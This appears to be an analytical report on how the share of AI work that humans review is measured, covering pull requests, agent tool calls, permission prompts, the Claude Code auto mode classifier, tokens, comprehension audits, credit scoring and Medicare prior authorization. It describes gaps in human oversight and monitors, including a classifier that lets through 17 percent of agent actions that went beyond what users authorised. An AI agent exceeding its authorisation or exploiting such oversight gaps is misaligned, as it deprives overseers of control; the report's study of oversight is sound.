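When a bot opens the pull request, everyone who comments counts as an outsider, including the developer who gave the agent the job. If she opens it from her own account, nothing she reads or writes counts as review. The same AI-written change, checked with the same care, would count as reviewed in the first case and unreviewed in the second. Some of the gap between 99 and 25 percent comes from which account opened the pull request rather than how closely anyone checked the change.

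The rule cannot explain the gap between 25 and 79 percent, because both figures exclude the person who opened the pull request. The type of contributor seems to matter here. Most of the merged pull requests in the 25 percent group came from people who owned none of the project's existing code, and 87 percent of those pull requests got no outside feedback, compared with 61 percent for contributors in the top half by code ownership. This is odd, because newcomers working without AI got at least as much feedback as established contributors. Gao and colleagues suspect that the AI-assisted changes were mostly easy, but they did not test this.

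### A few busy projects and accounts

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. They found a gap between AI-assisted and other pull requests, which disappeared when they weighted by contributor.

In the pooled data, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others in every one of those nine months, and 8.1 points is the median monthly gap. For the other weighting, the researchers worked out a rate for each repository and averaged the rates in proportion to each repository's number of core contributors:

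| Month | Weighting | Without detected AI | With detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Each pull request equally | 79.8% | 61.9% |
| February 2026 | Each contributor equally | 76.3% | 74.6% |
| June 2026 | Each pull request equally | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| June 2026 | Each contributor equally | 78.2% | 78.1% |

Weighting by contributor can raise the measured coverage of AI-assisted work. In an invented example, two repositories each merge 1,000 AI-assisted pull requests. The first has 100 contributors and people review 80 percent of these pull requests, while the second has five contributors and people review 40 percent. Pooled coverage is 60 percent, but coverage weighted by contributor is 78 percent, because the second repository has only five of the 105 contributors.

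The pooled rate measures how much of the AI code that entered these projects was unreviewed, however few people produced it. The contributor-weighted rate is better for judging whether teams generally treat AI-assisted work differently, and in this data they mostly don't.

Those percentages leave out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call these accounts fleet operators based on volume alone, and did not establish whether the accounts used AI. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20 percent in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from about 5 to 15 percent.

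Excluding the fleet accounts, which mass-produce changes, makes coverage look steady. People reviewed 77 percent of merged pull requests in both early 2024 and June 2026 when these accounts are left out, but coverage fell from 76 to 68 percent when they are included. There are reasonable grounds for excluding them, since their changes may be routine, but an organisation that did the same in its own figures would be dropping the work that people review least.

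### Longer pull requests and the lines inside them

The share of pull requests reviewed can also hold steady because pull requests are getting longer. Bodkin and colleagues found that, for changes without detected AI, the review rate stayed near 80 percent while human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. The comment rate includes only merged pull requests that a person reviewed, so skipped reviews cannot have caused the fall. It counts comments that reviewers attached to particular places in the code and excludes general remarks in a review's summary.

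Dividing the total lines by the number of reviewed pull requests gives their average length, and from that the number of comments each one received:

| Reviewed pull requests | Average lines | Comments per thousand lines | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, no detected AI | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no detected AI | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, detected AI | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

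Comments per line fell because comments per pull request fell by about a quarter and pull requests got longer. In June 2026, reviewers left the same number of comments per change on AI-assisted changes as on others. AI-assisted changes had fewer comments per line only because they were longer.

Some of those lines may not have needed review, because the count includes files that a program generated or a developer copied in from elsewhere, up to 20,000 lines per pull request. The halving is therefore suggestive of thinner attention, as Bodkin and colleagues put it, but it doesn't show that people read half as much of the code that needed review.

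Pull requests also got larger at the company that He and colleagues studied. The median rose from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with 500 lines or more rose from 10 to 14 percent. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers elsewhere, at a large multinational software company. Of those who could compare, 60 percent said they had met oversized changes more often since AI-assisted coding began, and 13 percent said less often. In the same survey, 47 percent said it was now more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19 percent said it was less common.

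To turn coverage by pull request into coverage by line, an analyst needs two more quantities. The number of lines people read is the number of reviewed pull requests, times their average length, times the share of each that reviewers read. Dividing by all the lines gives

**line coverage = pull-request coverage × (average length of reviewed ÷ average length of all) × share of lines read in reviewed ones**

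Suppose people review 80 percent of pull requests, regardless of length, and have time to read 300 lines of each. If every pull request has 366 lines, they read 82 percent of each one they open and 66 percent of all lines. If every pull request has 603 lines, they read about half of each one they open and 40 percent of all lines. The share of pull requests reviewed is 80 percent in both cases. The 300-line limit is an assumption, but any fixed limit produces the same pattern once pull requests grow beyond it.

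The share of pull requests reviewed can differ widely from the share of lines reviewed when people choose what to review by length. If a team produces 90 changes of 50 lines and 10 of 1,500, and reviews only the short ones, it covers 90 percent of its pull requests and at most 23 percent of its lines. A team that favors long changes would cover a larger share of its lines than of its pull requests.

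None of these studies reports coverage by line, because the records don't contain the last term of the formula. The closest evidence is inline comments. As *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) explains, each inline comment belongs to a specific block of changed lines, so it shows where the reviewer had something to say. A reviewer who reads forty blocks and objects to one comments only on that one. Counting commented blocks would therefore understate how much people read, and the undercount would be largest when the code was good.

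Counting by pull request can also hide unreviewed documents. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a particular project. AI wrote about a third of the 2,870 changes to such files, and 69 percent of the changes were part of larger pull requests that also contained code. In 67 percent of the changes, the file was new, so the reviewer had no earlier version to compare it with. A person may comment on the code and approve the whole pull request without considering the instructions. The entire pull request would then count as reviewed, even though nobody had evaluated the instruction file.

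The choice of unit also matters outside software, as in the Securities and Exchange Commission's reviews of annual reports. The share of pages it reviews would be lower than the share of companies, but most of the files its inspectors examined don't contain enough information to calculate the share of pages.

### Reading that leaves no record

These percentages count only recorded review. They miss reading that leaves no record and include approvals given without reading, so the true share may be higher or lower.

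Many pull requests are approved without comments, so requiring a comment greatly lowers coverage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, it falls from 89 to 39 percent in the earlier period and from 68 to 21 percent in the later one. In the AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people reviewed roughly three quarters of the pull requests outside the fleet accounts but left an inline comment on only 20 to 26 percent. In both places, about half of all pull requests count as reviewed only if no comment is required.

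If we assume that everyone who commented had looked at the change, and that nobody looked at the changes without a human review, the company's figures put real coverage at 39 + 50a percent earlier and 21 + 47a percent later, where a is the share of silent approvals in which the approver really read something. Coverage fell from 39 to 21 percent if no silent approver read anything, and from 89 to 68 percent if all of them did. The level is therefore very uncertain, but the drop is between 18 and 21 points for any value of a, as long as a stayed the same.

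Approvers would have had to become much more diligent to keep the share of changes that people actually read from falling. If they had read half of the changes they silently approved in the earlier period, they would have needed to read 91 percent in the later one, while each reviewer's load roughly doubled. In interviews at the company that Newman and colleagues studied, developers instead described pressure to approve quickly, and one said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

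For public projects, the share reviewed is uncertain mostly because, as Duma and colleagues warn, maintainers may inspect a pull request without leaving a comment. If they silently read half of the agents' pull requests that have no human comment, the share reviewed is 58 percent rather than 15.9 percent.

Silent reading can also hide a difference between two groups. In the shared projects, human participation was about 30 percent for both agent-written and human-written changes. Suppose maintainers silently read 60 percent of the remaining human-written changes but only 40 percent of the remaining agent-written ones. Real coverage would then be about 72 percent for human-written changes and 58 percent for agent-written ones, while the recorded figure for both would still be about 30 percent.

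Requiring a comment is no longer a complete safeguard against empty approvals, because some reviewers now use AI to write their comments. Newman and colleagues asked 996 developers how they use AI in review. Of these, 23 percent had it generate comments and post them automatically without edits, and 13 percent posted unedited AI comments by hand. If such a comment appears under a developer's name, a researcher may count it as a substantive human review even if no person has read the code. The survey also found that 79 percent used AI to help them understand a pull request, which may involve close attention but need not leave any record on the pull request.

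Logs of developers' sessions with AI agents may contain some of the missing evidence. Bodkin and colleagues propose using these logs to guide their comprehension audits, and suggest measuring how often and how long people inspect an agent's output. Most of these measures need a company's internal data, and nobody has piloted them yet.

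## How much is reviewed when agent actions, tokens or whole tasks are counted?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from their logs of what agents do on their models. The figures count tool calls, turns, sessions, spending on tokens and whole tasks. Most measure only something close to review, such as whether a person was present or had to step in.

### How many agent actions involve a person

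Anthropic's autonomy study uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made in late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could not inspect the calls by hand because of privacy rules, so Claude classified them. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

| What Claude judged to be true | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval | 80% |
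| A person was in the loop in some way | 73% |
| The action was irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer | 0.8% |

The 73 percent figure is the closest measure of review coverage. The 80 percent figure includes protections that need no person, such as a rule that an agent may write to only one folder.

Even the 73 percent is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the logs, because Claude tended to overcount it. For example, it could count a person as involved when the conversation contained a human's words only because the agent was moderating them. If a tenth of the calls counted as involving a person were errors of this kind, the true share would be about 66 percent.

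Being "in the loop" can also mean different things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for an agent's user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help with particular steps. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, but may be unable to edit the output or take over, and may never see an individual action. In this scheme the user can also be another AI, so an "approver" is not always a person.

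Claude judged each call in the context of its conversation, so it may have counted many calls as reviewed because of a single earlier instruction from a person. In the invoice example, a similar rule raised the share of actions counted as reviewed from 0.4 to 28 percent.

### When agents take on harder work

People were involved in 87 percent of calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 percent of calls on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

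Because of this difference, the overall figure depends on which tasks the calls come from. Long tasks carry more weight in a sample of calls. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 simple tasks of five calls each and 100 complex tasks of 200 calls each, with people involved at the rates above. The complex tasks are 9 percent of the tasks but 80 percent of the calls. People are involved in 71 percent of all calls, but calculating the share for each task and then averaging those shares gives 85 percent.

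The overall figure can also fall when nobody changes how they supervise agents. If all calls came from either minimal- or high-complexity tasks, the result would be:

| High-complexity share of calls | Calls with a person involved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 85% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 70% | 73% |

Complex calls could rise from 10 to 50 percent of a company's calls without any additional complex tasks. If each complex task took nine times as many calls, 100 complex calls for every 900 simple ones would become 900 for every 900. Coverage would drop by eight points, even though people were involved in each kind of work at the same rate as before.

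The overall review rate can fall even when the rate rises at each level of complexity. Suppose the rate rose to 69 percent for high-complexity work and 89 percent for the rest, while the high-complexity share grew from 10 to 50 percent. The overall rate would fall from 85 to 79 percent. An analyst can remove this effect by applying the new rates to the old mix of work, which gives 87 percent. A company could raise its overall rate just by giving its agents more trivial jobs.

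### Sessions and turns show opposite trends

The rise in both automatic approval and interruptions among experienced Claude Code users looks like a decline in oversight by session and an increase by turn:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The researchers also mention other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and because Claude Code asks for approval by default, some of the shift may only reflect people changing that setting.

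Counting interruptions by action could reverse the trend again. If a new user's turns averaged 10 actions and an experienced user's averaged 30, the new user would interrupt once in 200 actions and the experienced user once in about 333. The experienced user would interrupt nearly twice as often per turn but two fifths less often per action. These action counts are invented, but real turns vary widely in duration. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

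People may also intervene fewer times per session because the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Counts of approvals and interruptions also leave out the times when the agent stops to ask the user something. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. About 35 percent of its stops offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11 percent ask for approval before an action. A person who picks one of three proposed designs has probably influenced the result more than someone who approves thirty file edits, but would score lower on a count of approvals.

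### Permission prompts

A permission prompt lets the user approve or refuse a particular action before it happens. Prompts are a convenient unit because software records every answer, but they cover only the actions that trigger one.

According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code by default asks before changing files or running most commands, but not before reading. The post introduced a sandbox, which limits the agent to chosen folders and internet addresses and lets it run commands inside those limits without asking. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut prompts by 84 percent in its internal use.

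Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 600 of them trigger a prompt, which the user always answers. Applying the 84 percent reduction gives:

| | Without the sandbox | With the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts, all answered by the user | 600 | 96 |
| Coverage by prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage by action | 60% | 9.6% |

A company that reports "users decide on every permission request" could still report this, even though people now decide on fewer than a sixth as many actions as before.

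Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of the prompts asking them to approve an action. This is not the share of actions reviewed, since users also review the actions they refuse. Nor does it show how carefully they looked. They may have read every prompt and found most actions fine, or they may have clicked without reading. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after many prompts.

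If fatigue is severe, showing fewer prompts can lead a user to consider more actions. In the example, a user who read one prompt in ten without the sandbox considered 60 actions. If she reads all 96 prompts with the sandbox, she considers 96 actions, even though coverage by action has fallen from 60 to 9.6 percent. If she read more than 16 percent of prompts without the sandbox, she was already considering more than 96 actions, so the sandbox must reduce that number.

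Auto mode removes most of the remaining prompts by giving the decision to another AI model. Anthropic launched it as a preview on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on three of its paid plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

The model that makes these decisions, called a classifier, also checks only some actions. In the design Anthropic describes, file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check. The classifier checks the rest, including most commands, web requests and the launch of further agents. When it blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer alternative, and a person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

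A session may run for a long time before it reaches 20 blocks. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If such blocks fell at random in a session with no dangerous actions, reaching 20 would take about 5,000 actions on average. The classifier also let through 17 percent of a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic says auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

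The amount of work in one action varies, because an agent can combine many steps into one. It can delete 50 files with 50 separate tool calls or with a single command. If the user reviews and approves just one tool call in each case, the share of deletion actions reviewed is 2 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second. Launching a second agent also counts as one action, though that agent may take hundreds of its own.

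A person can also review all of the finished work without reviewing any of the agent's actions as they happen. For example, a developer can turn on automatic approval, leave the room, and later read every changed line before submitting the code.

### Which tokens to count

Counting tokens requires deciding which ones are the AI's work. A model takes instructions, files and tool results as input, and generates reasoning, tool commands and finally the text that the user receives. Users often see the reasoning only as a summary or not at all.

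Much of the model's input is repeated text, because the agent's software usually resends the whole conversation at every step. Providers can temporarily store, or cache, the repeated part and charge less for it, but it may still count toward the total number of tokens.

Consider an invented task that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files. The agent takes 50 actions. For each one, the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token command, and the tool returns 600 tokens. The model then writes a 1,000-token report, which a person reads in full. If the software resends everything at each step, that one reading gives five different figures:

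| Tokens in the denominator | Total | Share the person read |
|---|---|---|
| The delivered report | 1,000 | 100% |
| The report and the commands | 6,000 | 17% |
| Everything the model wrote, including reasoning | 21,000 | 4.8% |
| Everything the model wrote or was given, counted once | 61,000 | 1.6% |
| Every token processed, including repeats | 1,806,000 | 0.06% |

The last two denominators are too broad for measuring review coverage because they include text that the AI did not produce. Reasoning that the provider keeps secret should also be excluded, since nobody could have reviewed it. About 97 percent of the tokens behind the 0.06 percent figure are earlier text sent again, so the figure can sound more alarming than it should.

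People use agents too heavily to read all of the agents' work, whether it is counted in actions, tokens or whole tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median member of its research organisation, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI processing a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The figure at the 90th percentile was more than $7,000.

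OpenAI gives these amounts in dollars, so converting them to tokens requires an assumed price. The average price per token would be low if most tokens were cached input and high if most were newly written text. At the speed assumed for the invoice memos, a person reads about 20,000 tokens an hour, or 160,000 in an eight-hour day of only reading.

| Assumed price per million tokens | Share of $600 of tokens a person could read | Share of $7,000 of tokens a person could read |
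|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| $5 | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| $25 | 0.7% | 0.06% |

Counting only the tokens the model wrote raises the lowest estimate. If the $1 price reflects the same mix of tokens as the invented task, the model wrote about 1.2 percent of them. In a full day of reading, the median researcher could then cover roughly 1 or 2 percent of what their agents wrote, and the heaviest users would cover 0.2 percent or less.

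Counting time makes the gap look smaller. OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If everyone there spent the whole workday watching one agent at a time, they could watch about 32 percent of the agents' running time.

Reading more tokens does not necessarily mean catching more mistakes. The auto mode classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which in the invented task would be less than a quarter of what the model wrote. When Anthropic also gave it the agent's other messages and the tool results, it got worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The company thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's account to influence the judgement. People may respond differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that a check is better when it covers a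 larger share of tokens.

### Interventions in whole tasks

The published figures for whole tasks mostly describe how much help the AI needed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' agents succeeded at their tasks and whether a person had stepped in. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

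People can intervene in an agent's work without reviewing the result. For example, a researcher might tell an agent halfway through to use a different dataset, then accept its conclusions without reading them. People can also review the work without intervening, by letting the agent finish and then checking every line.

The denominator is also unsuitable for measuring coverage because it excludes tasks that failed or had an uncertain outcome. A person may have examined a failed result closely and rejected it, and a coverage figure should count that review. Some tasks may also have succeeded because a person intervened, so the share of successful tasks with an intervention may differ from the share among all tasks.

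As with any-part coverage, longer tasks raise the share of tasks with at least one intervention, even when people step in no more often per hour. If half of six-hour tasks have at least one intervention, and the chance of one is the same for every hour of work, that chance is about 11 percent an hour. At the same rate, people would intervene in about 6 percent of half-hour tasks and 99 percent of 40-hour tasks.

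Bodkin and colleagues report Anthropic's published estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, and that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90 percent. AI "leads" when it is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs.

The definition of "leads" includes human approval, so taken literally, people approve all of the 26 percent that Claude leads. The share that people review therefore can't be calculated by subtracting 26 percent from 100. If Claude's share doubled, people could still approve all of the work. The definition does not require them to read the outputs before approving them or, as Bodkin and colleagues object, to understand them.

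### Contributions and the number of audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose the contribution as the unit. They define it as a meaningful piece of research or development work that changes an organisation's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. Adding a new dataset to a model's training would be one contribution, as would a completed experiment with its conclusion. A contribution can span many pull requests or agent runs because the unit is meant to match what people are responsible for. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much the AI did.

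Their comprehension audits test that responsibility. Independent auditors study a contribution and then question the people behind it, for perhaps 90 minutes. At least one of those people must be able to explain each important aspect, but no single person has to know everything. One critical gap is enough to fail the audit, and failure would pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution.

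This is a demanding unit to review. For a trial with 22 audits, the proposal estimates about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours each, plus about 150 hours from the laboratory's staff. Auditors therefore have to work from a sample. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen contributions they must audit to have a given chance of meeting at least one failure:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
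|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The table follows from the any-part formula. With a 5 percent failure rate and 45 audits, the formula gives 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90 percent.

For a large organisation, these numbers barely depend on how many contributions there are. Auditing 45 of 900 contributions covers 5 percent of them and auditing 45 of 9,000 covers 0.5 percent, but both give about a 90 percent chance of finding a failure. An organisation can therefore learn whether failures are common even with very low coverage.

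If 45 of the 900 contributions would fail, 45 audits would find about two of them on average and miss about 43. Rarer failures take far more audits to find. At a failure rate of 1 percent, auditors would need 230 audits for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, which would take more than two years at the trial's planned pace of two a week. When failure rates are low, Bodkin and colleagues recommend that auditors look for warning signs instead of relying on chance.

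The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If failures cluster in one team that has stopped reading its agents' work, auditors who mostly visit other teams can miss the problem more often than the table implies, so it makes sense to spread some of the random audits across teams, as the proposal allows.

### Approving every action or understanding the result

Neither Anthropic nor Bodkin and colleagues would be satisfied if a person clicked "approve" on every action, but they want different alternatives.

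Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wants people to be able to see clearly what an agent is doing and to stop or redirect it easily. Its main evidence is that experienced users interrupt more often even as they approve fewer individual actions, which suggests that they are still watching. Anthropic sells these agents, and approval prompts make them slower to use, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

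Bodkin and colleagues reply that interventions are weak evidence of understanding. A person may step in because a test failed or the output looked wrong, without knowing how the code works. Anthropic's own breakdown of interruptions partly supports this objection. In 32 percent of cases, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which probably took some understanding. But in 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

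They also argue that watching may work less well as people hand over more of the work. They cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at debugging. Someone who no longer understands a system may not know when to stop it. Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence comes mostly from software, where people can test a result before using it, and that this kind of supervision may develop more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

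Nobody has tried audits at a leading AI laboratory, so the case for them rests more on argument than on results. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if every team passed in a trial, it could mean either that the staff understood their work well or that the audit was poor at finding gaps.

Different work would meet each standard. A developer who watches an agent for a month, stops it twice and cannot explain the finished system has supervised it in roughly Anthropic's sense, but would fail the audit. A colleague who ignores the agent until it finishes and then studies the result until she can explain every part would have a good chance of passing. But she would not have been there to stop the agent if it sent the wrong email to a customer in the first week.

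## What counts as one decision or one transaction?

Software logs list an agent's actions, but a decision may not appear among them. Suppose a company asks an agent to find candidates for a job, and 40 people apply. The agent runs one search that drops the 22 applicants with less than five years' experience. It reads the other 18 applications and sends the manager a shortlist of five. She interviews all five and hires one.

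| What the analyst counts as a decision | Total | Part that the manager reviewed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the job | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Accepting or rejecting each applicant | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| Rejecting an applicant | 39 | 4 | 10% |

The agent's log would contain about 20 actions: the search, 18 readings and a message to the manager. One of those actions rejected 22 people. None of the actions marks when the agent ranked one candidate fifth and another sixth, though someone missed an interview because of that ranking.

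The analyst can identify the 35 people the manager never saw, because the company has a list of everyone who applied. Often no such list exists. An agent might recommend three suppliers but overlook a cheaper fourth, or never suggest repairing the old machine instead of buying a new one, and the manager would choose among the three. To count what the agent left out, someone would have to work out independently which options existed, which means redoing much of the task.

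One option is to count outcomes for the people affected, so that each applicant counts as one decision, however the agent reached it. European data protection law also focuses on the person affected, but courts still have to determine which step in a chain of steps was the decision.

### The credit score and the refusal

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When software produces a score and a bank employee then acts on it, whether Article 22 applies depends on which of the two steps is the decision.

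The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

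The CJEU disagreed. It set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply, all of which the case met:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
- **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
- **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The German court had found that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

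Calculating a score is therefore itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have to explain it to the applicant, and the lender generally couldn't because it doesn't have the information.

This changes whether people count as having reviewed a decision. Suppose 300 people with low scores apply to a bank, and employees sign 294 refusals and grant six loans. People reviewed all 300 decisions if the bank's answer is the decision, but none if the score is, because the employees saw a finished number and could not check how SCHUFA produced it. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a commentary by the legal news service Law360, similarly concludes that human involvement at the banks made no difference, since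 people there followed the scores in almost every case.

The judgment sets no minimum for how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the lender's employees review anything, just as Claude Code users' high acceptance of permission prompts doesn't show how carefully they read them. To find out, an analyst would need to know how often the employees disagreed with the score when it was wrong.

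The ruling concerns decisions about individuals, so it doesn't cover the company that pays its suppliers through an agent. But by the same reasoning, if the company's finance office almost always follows the agent's memo, the memo's recommendation would count as the decision, and coverage by decision would fall from 2.5 percent to zero.

### When people review only the denials

American health insurers and public programmes often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get a treatment approved in advance for the insurer to pay for it. Until recently, Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, required this for only a short list of services. In January 2026 it began a six-state pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which private companies use AI and other technology to assess requests for more than a dozen services,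 including knee arthroscopy and implanted nerve stimulators.

WISeR raises the SCHUFA question again, because the companies assess requests but Medicare pays the claims. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. The outcomes sound more preliminary than that, because a request ends in either a "provisional affirmation" or a "non-affirmation", according to congress.wiki (2026), which reproduces the Congressional Record.

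A licensed clinician must review every non-affirmation, one of the two possible outcomes, according to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. For the other outcome, affirmation, the agency's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes the aim as "auto-approvals" wherever possible. In Oklahoma, the contractor's AI can only approve requests and passes the rest to a clinician, according to the company's own account, as relayed in Pennic's *AI Prior Authorization* (2025).

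Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 requests under such a rule. It approves 800 and proposes to deny 200. Clinicians review all 200, deny 150 and approve the other 50.

| What the analyst counts | Total | Reviewed by a clinician | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed denials | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Final denials | 150 | 150 | 100% |
| All decisions | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Final approvals | 850 | 50 | 6% |
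| Approvals by the AI | 800 | 0 | 0% |

The company could truthfully report that clinicians review 100 percent of denials. If the AI became more lenient and proposed only 50 denials, that figure would not change, but the share of all decisions that clinicians review would fall to 5 percent.

Nobody looks for mistakes among the 800 automatic approvals. If 5 percent of them were wrong, 40 patients would get a treatment that doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. Some of those treatments might harm them, and CMS gives the risk of harm as one reason for choosing these services. An appeal can also reveal a wrongful denial, but a doctor and patient who got the approval they wanted have no reason to complain. Reviewing even a few approvals would help. At a 5 percent error rate, checking 45 at random gives about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, as with the comprehension audits.

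There is still good reason to concentrate on denials, because WISeR's contractors earn a share of what Medicare saves when they turn a request down, which gives them a financial incentive to refuse too much. CMS also regularly audits whether their determinations match its coverage criteria. These audits could expose wrongful approvals too, but CMS's published terms don't specify whether auditors sample approvals.

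The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report on early figures from Texas, where about 62 percent of requests were approved at first and 84 percent in total after physician review. For every 1,000 requests, that is 620 initial approvals, 220 later ones and 160 denials. If software alone gave the initial approvals and physicians saw all the other requests, people reviewed 38 percent of requests and 26 percent of approvals. The physicians then approved 58 percent of the requests they saw, which suggests that their review mattered. We cannot tell from these figures how many of the 620 a physician would have refused. The Medicare Policy Initiative cautions that the figures cover one state and a short period.

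The WISeR pilot's rules remain in force. In July 2026, the Senate voted along party lines to defeat an attempt to end the pilot, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Hanson notes that the stopgap spending law that left the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026. CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

### One patient, several decisions

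WISeR's rules also make decisions hard to count. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times. If a clinician refuses a request twice and approves it on the third attempt, an analyst can count three decisions or one patient who got the treatment. CMS uses the broader unit when it pays contractors, who can earn only one payment per patient for a given service.

One reviewed refusal can decide several claims. CMS keeps a list of billing codes associated with each main procedure. If the contractor refuses the main procedure, Medicare also denies the associated claims without reviewing each one separately.

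Other rules change the denominator. A doctor can skip prior authorization and submit the claim after treatment, and a clinician then reviews the claim whatever the outcome. CMS also planned to introduce a "gold card" in 2026 that would exempt doctors whose requests nearly always meet the criteria. If the doctors behind 400 of the 800 automatic approvals got one, 600 requests would remain, and the same 200 reviews would cover 33 percent of them instead of 20 percent.

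It can even be unclear whether a decision has happened yet. In February, according to Hanson, CMS told the Arizona contractor, Zyter, it had learned that "no prior authorization determination letters had been sent" to doctors or patients. Zyter answered that the problems were technical and hadn't affected its clinical reviews. If Zyter was right, an analyst counting completed reviews would have found decisions, while one counting letters would have found none.

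### One click for fifty denials

A rule that a clinician must review every denial does little to specify how long a review should take. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong examined the PXDX system at the American health insurer Cigna in a 2023 investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. According to former employees' accounts in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), an algorithm flagged claims for tests or procedures that Cigna didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches.

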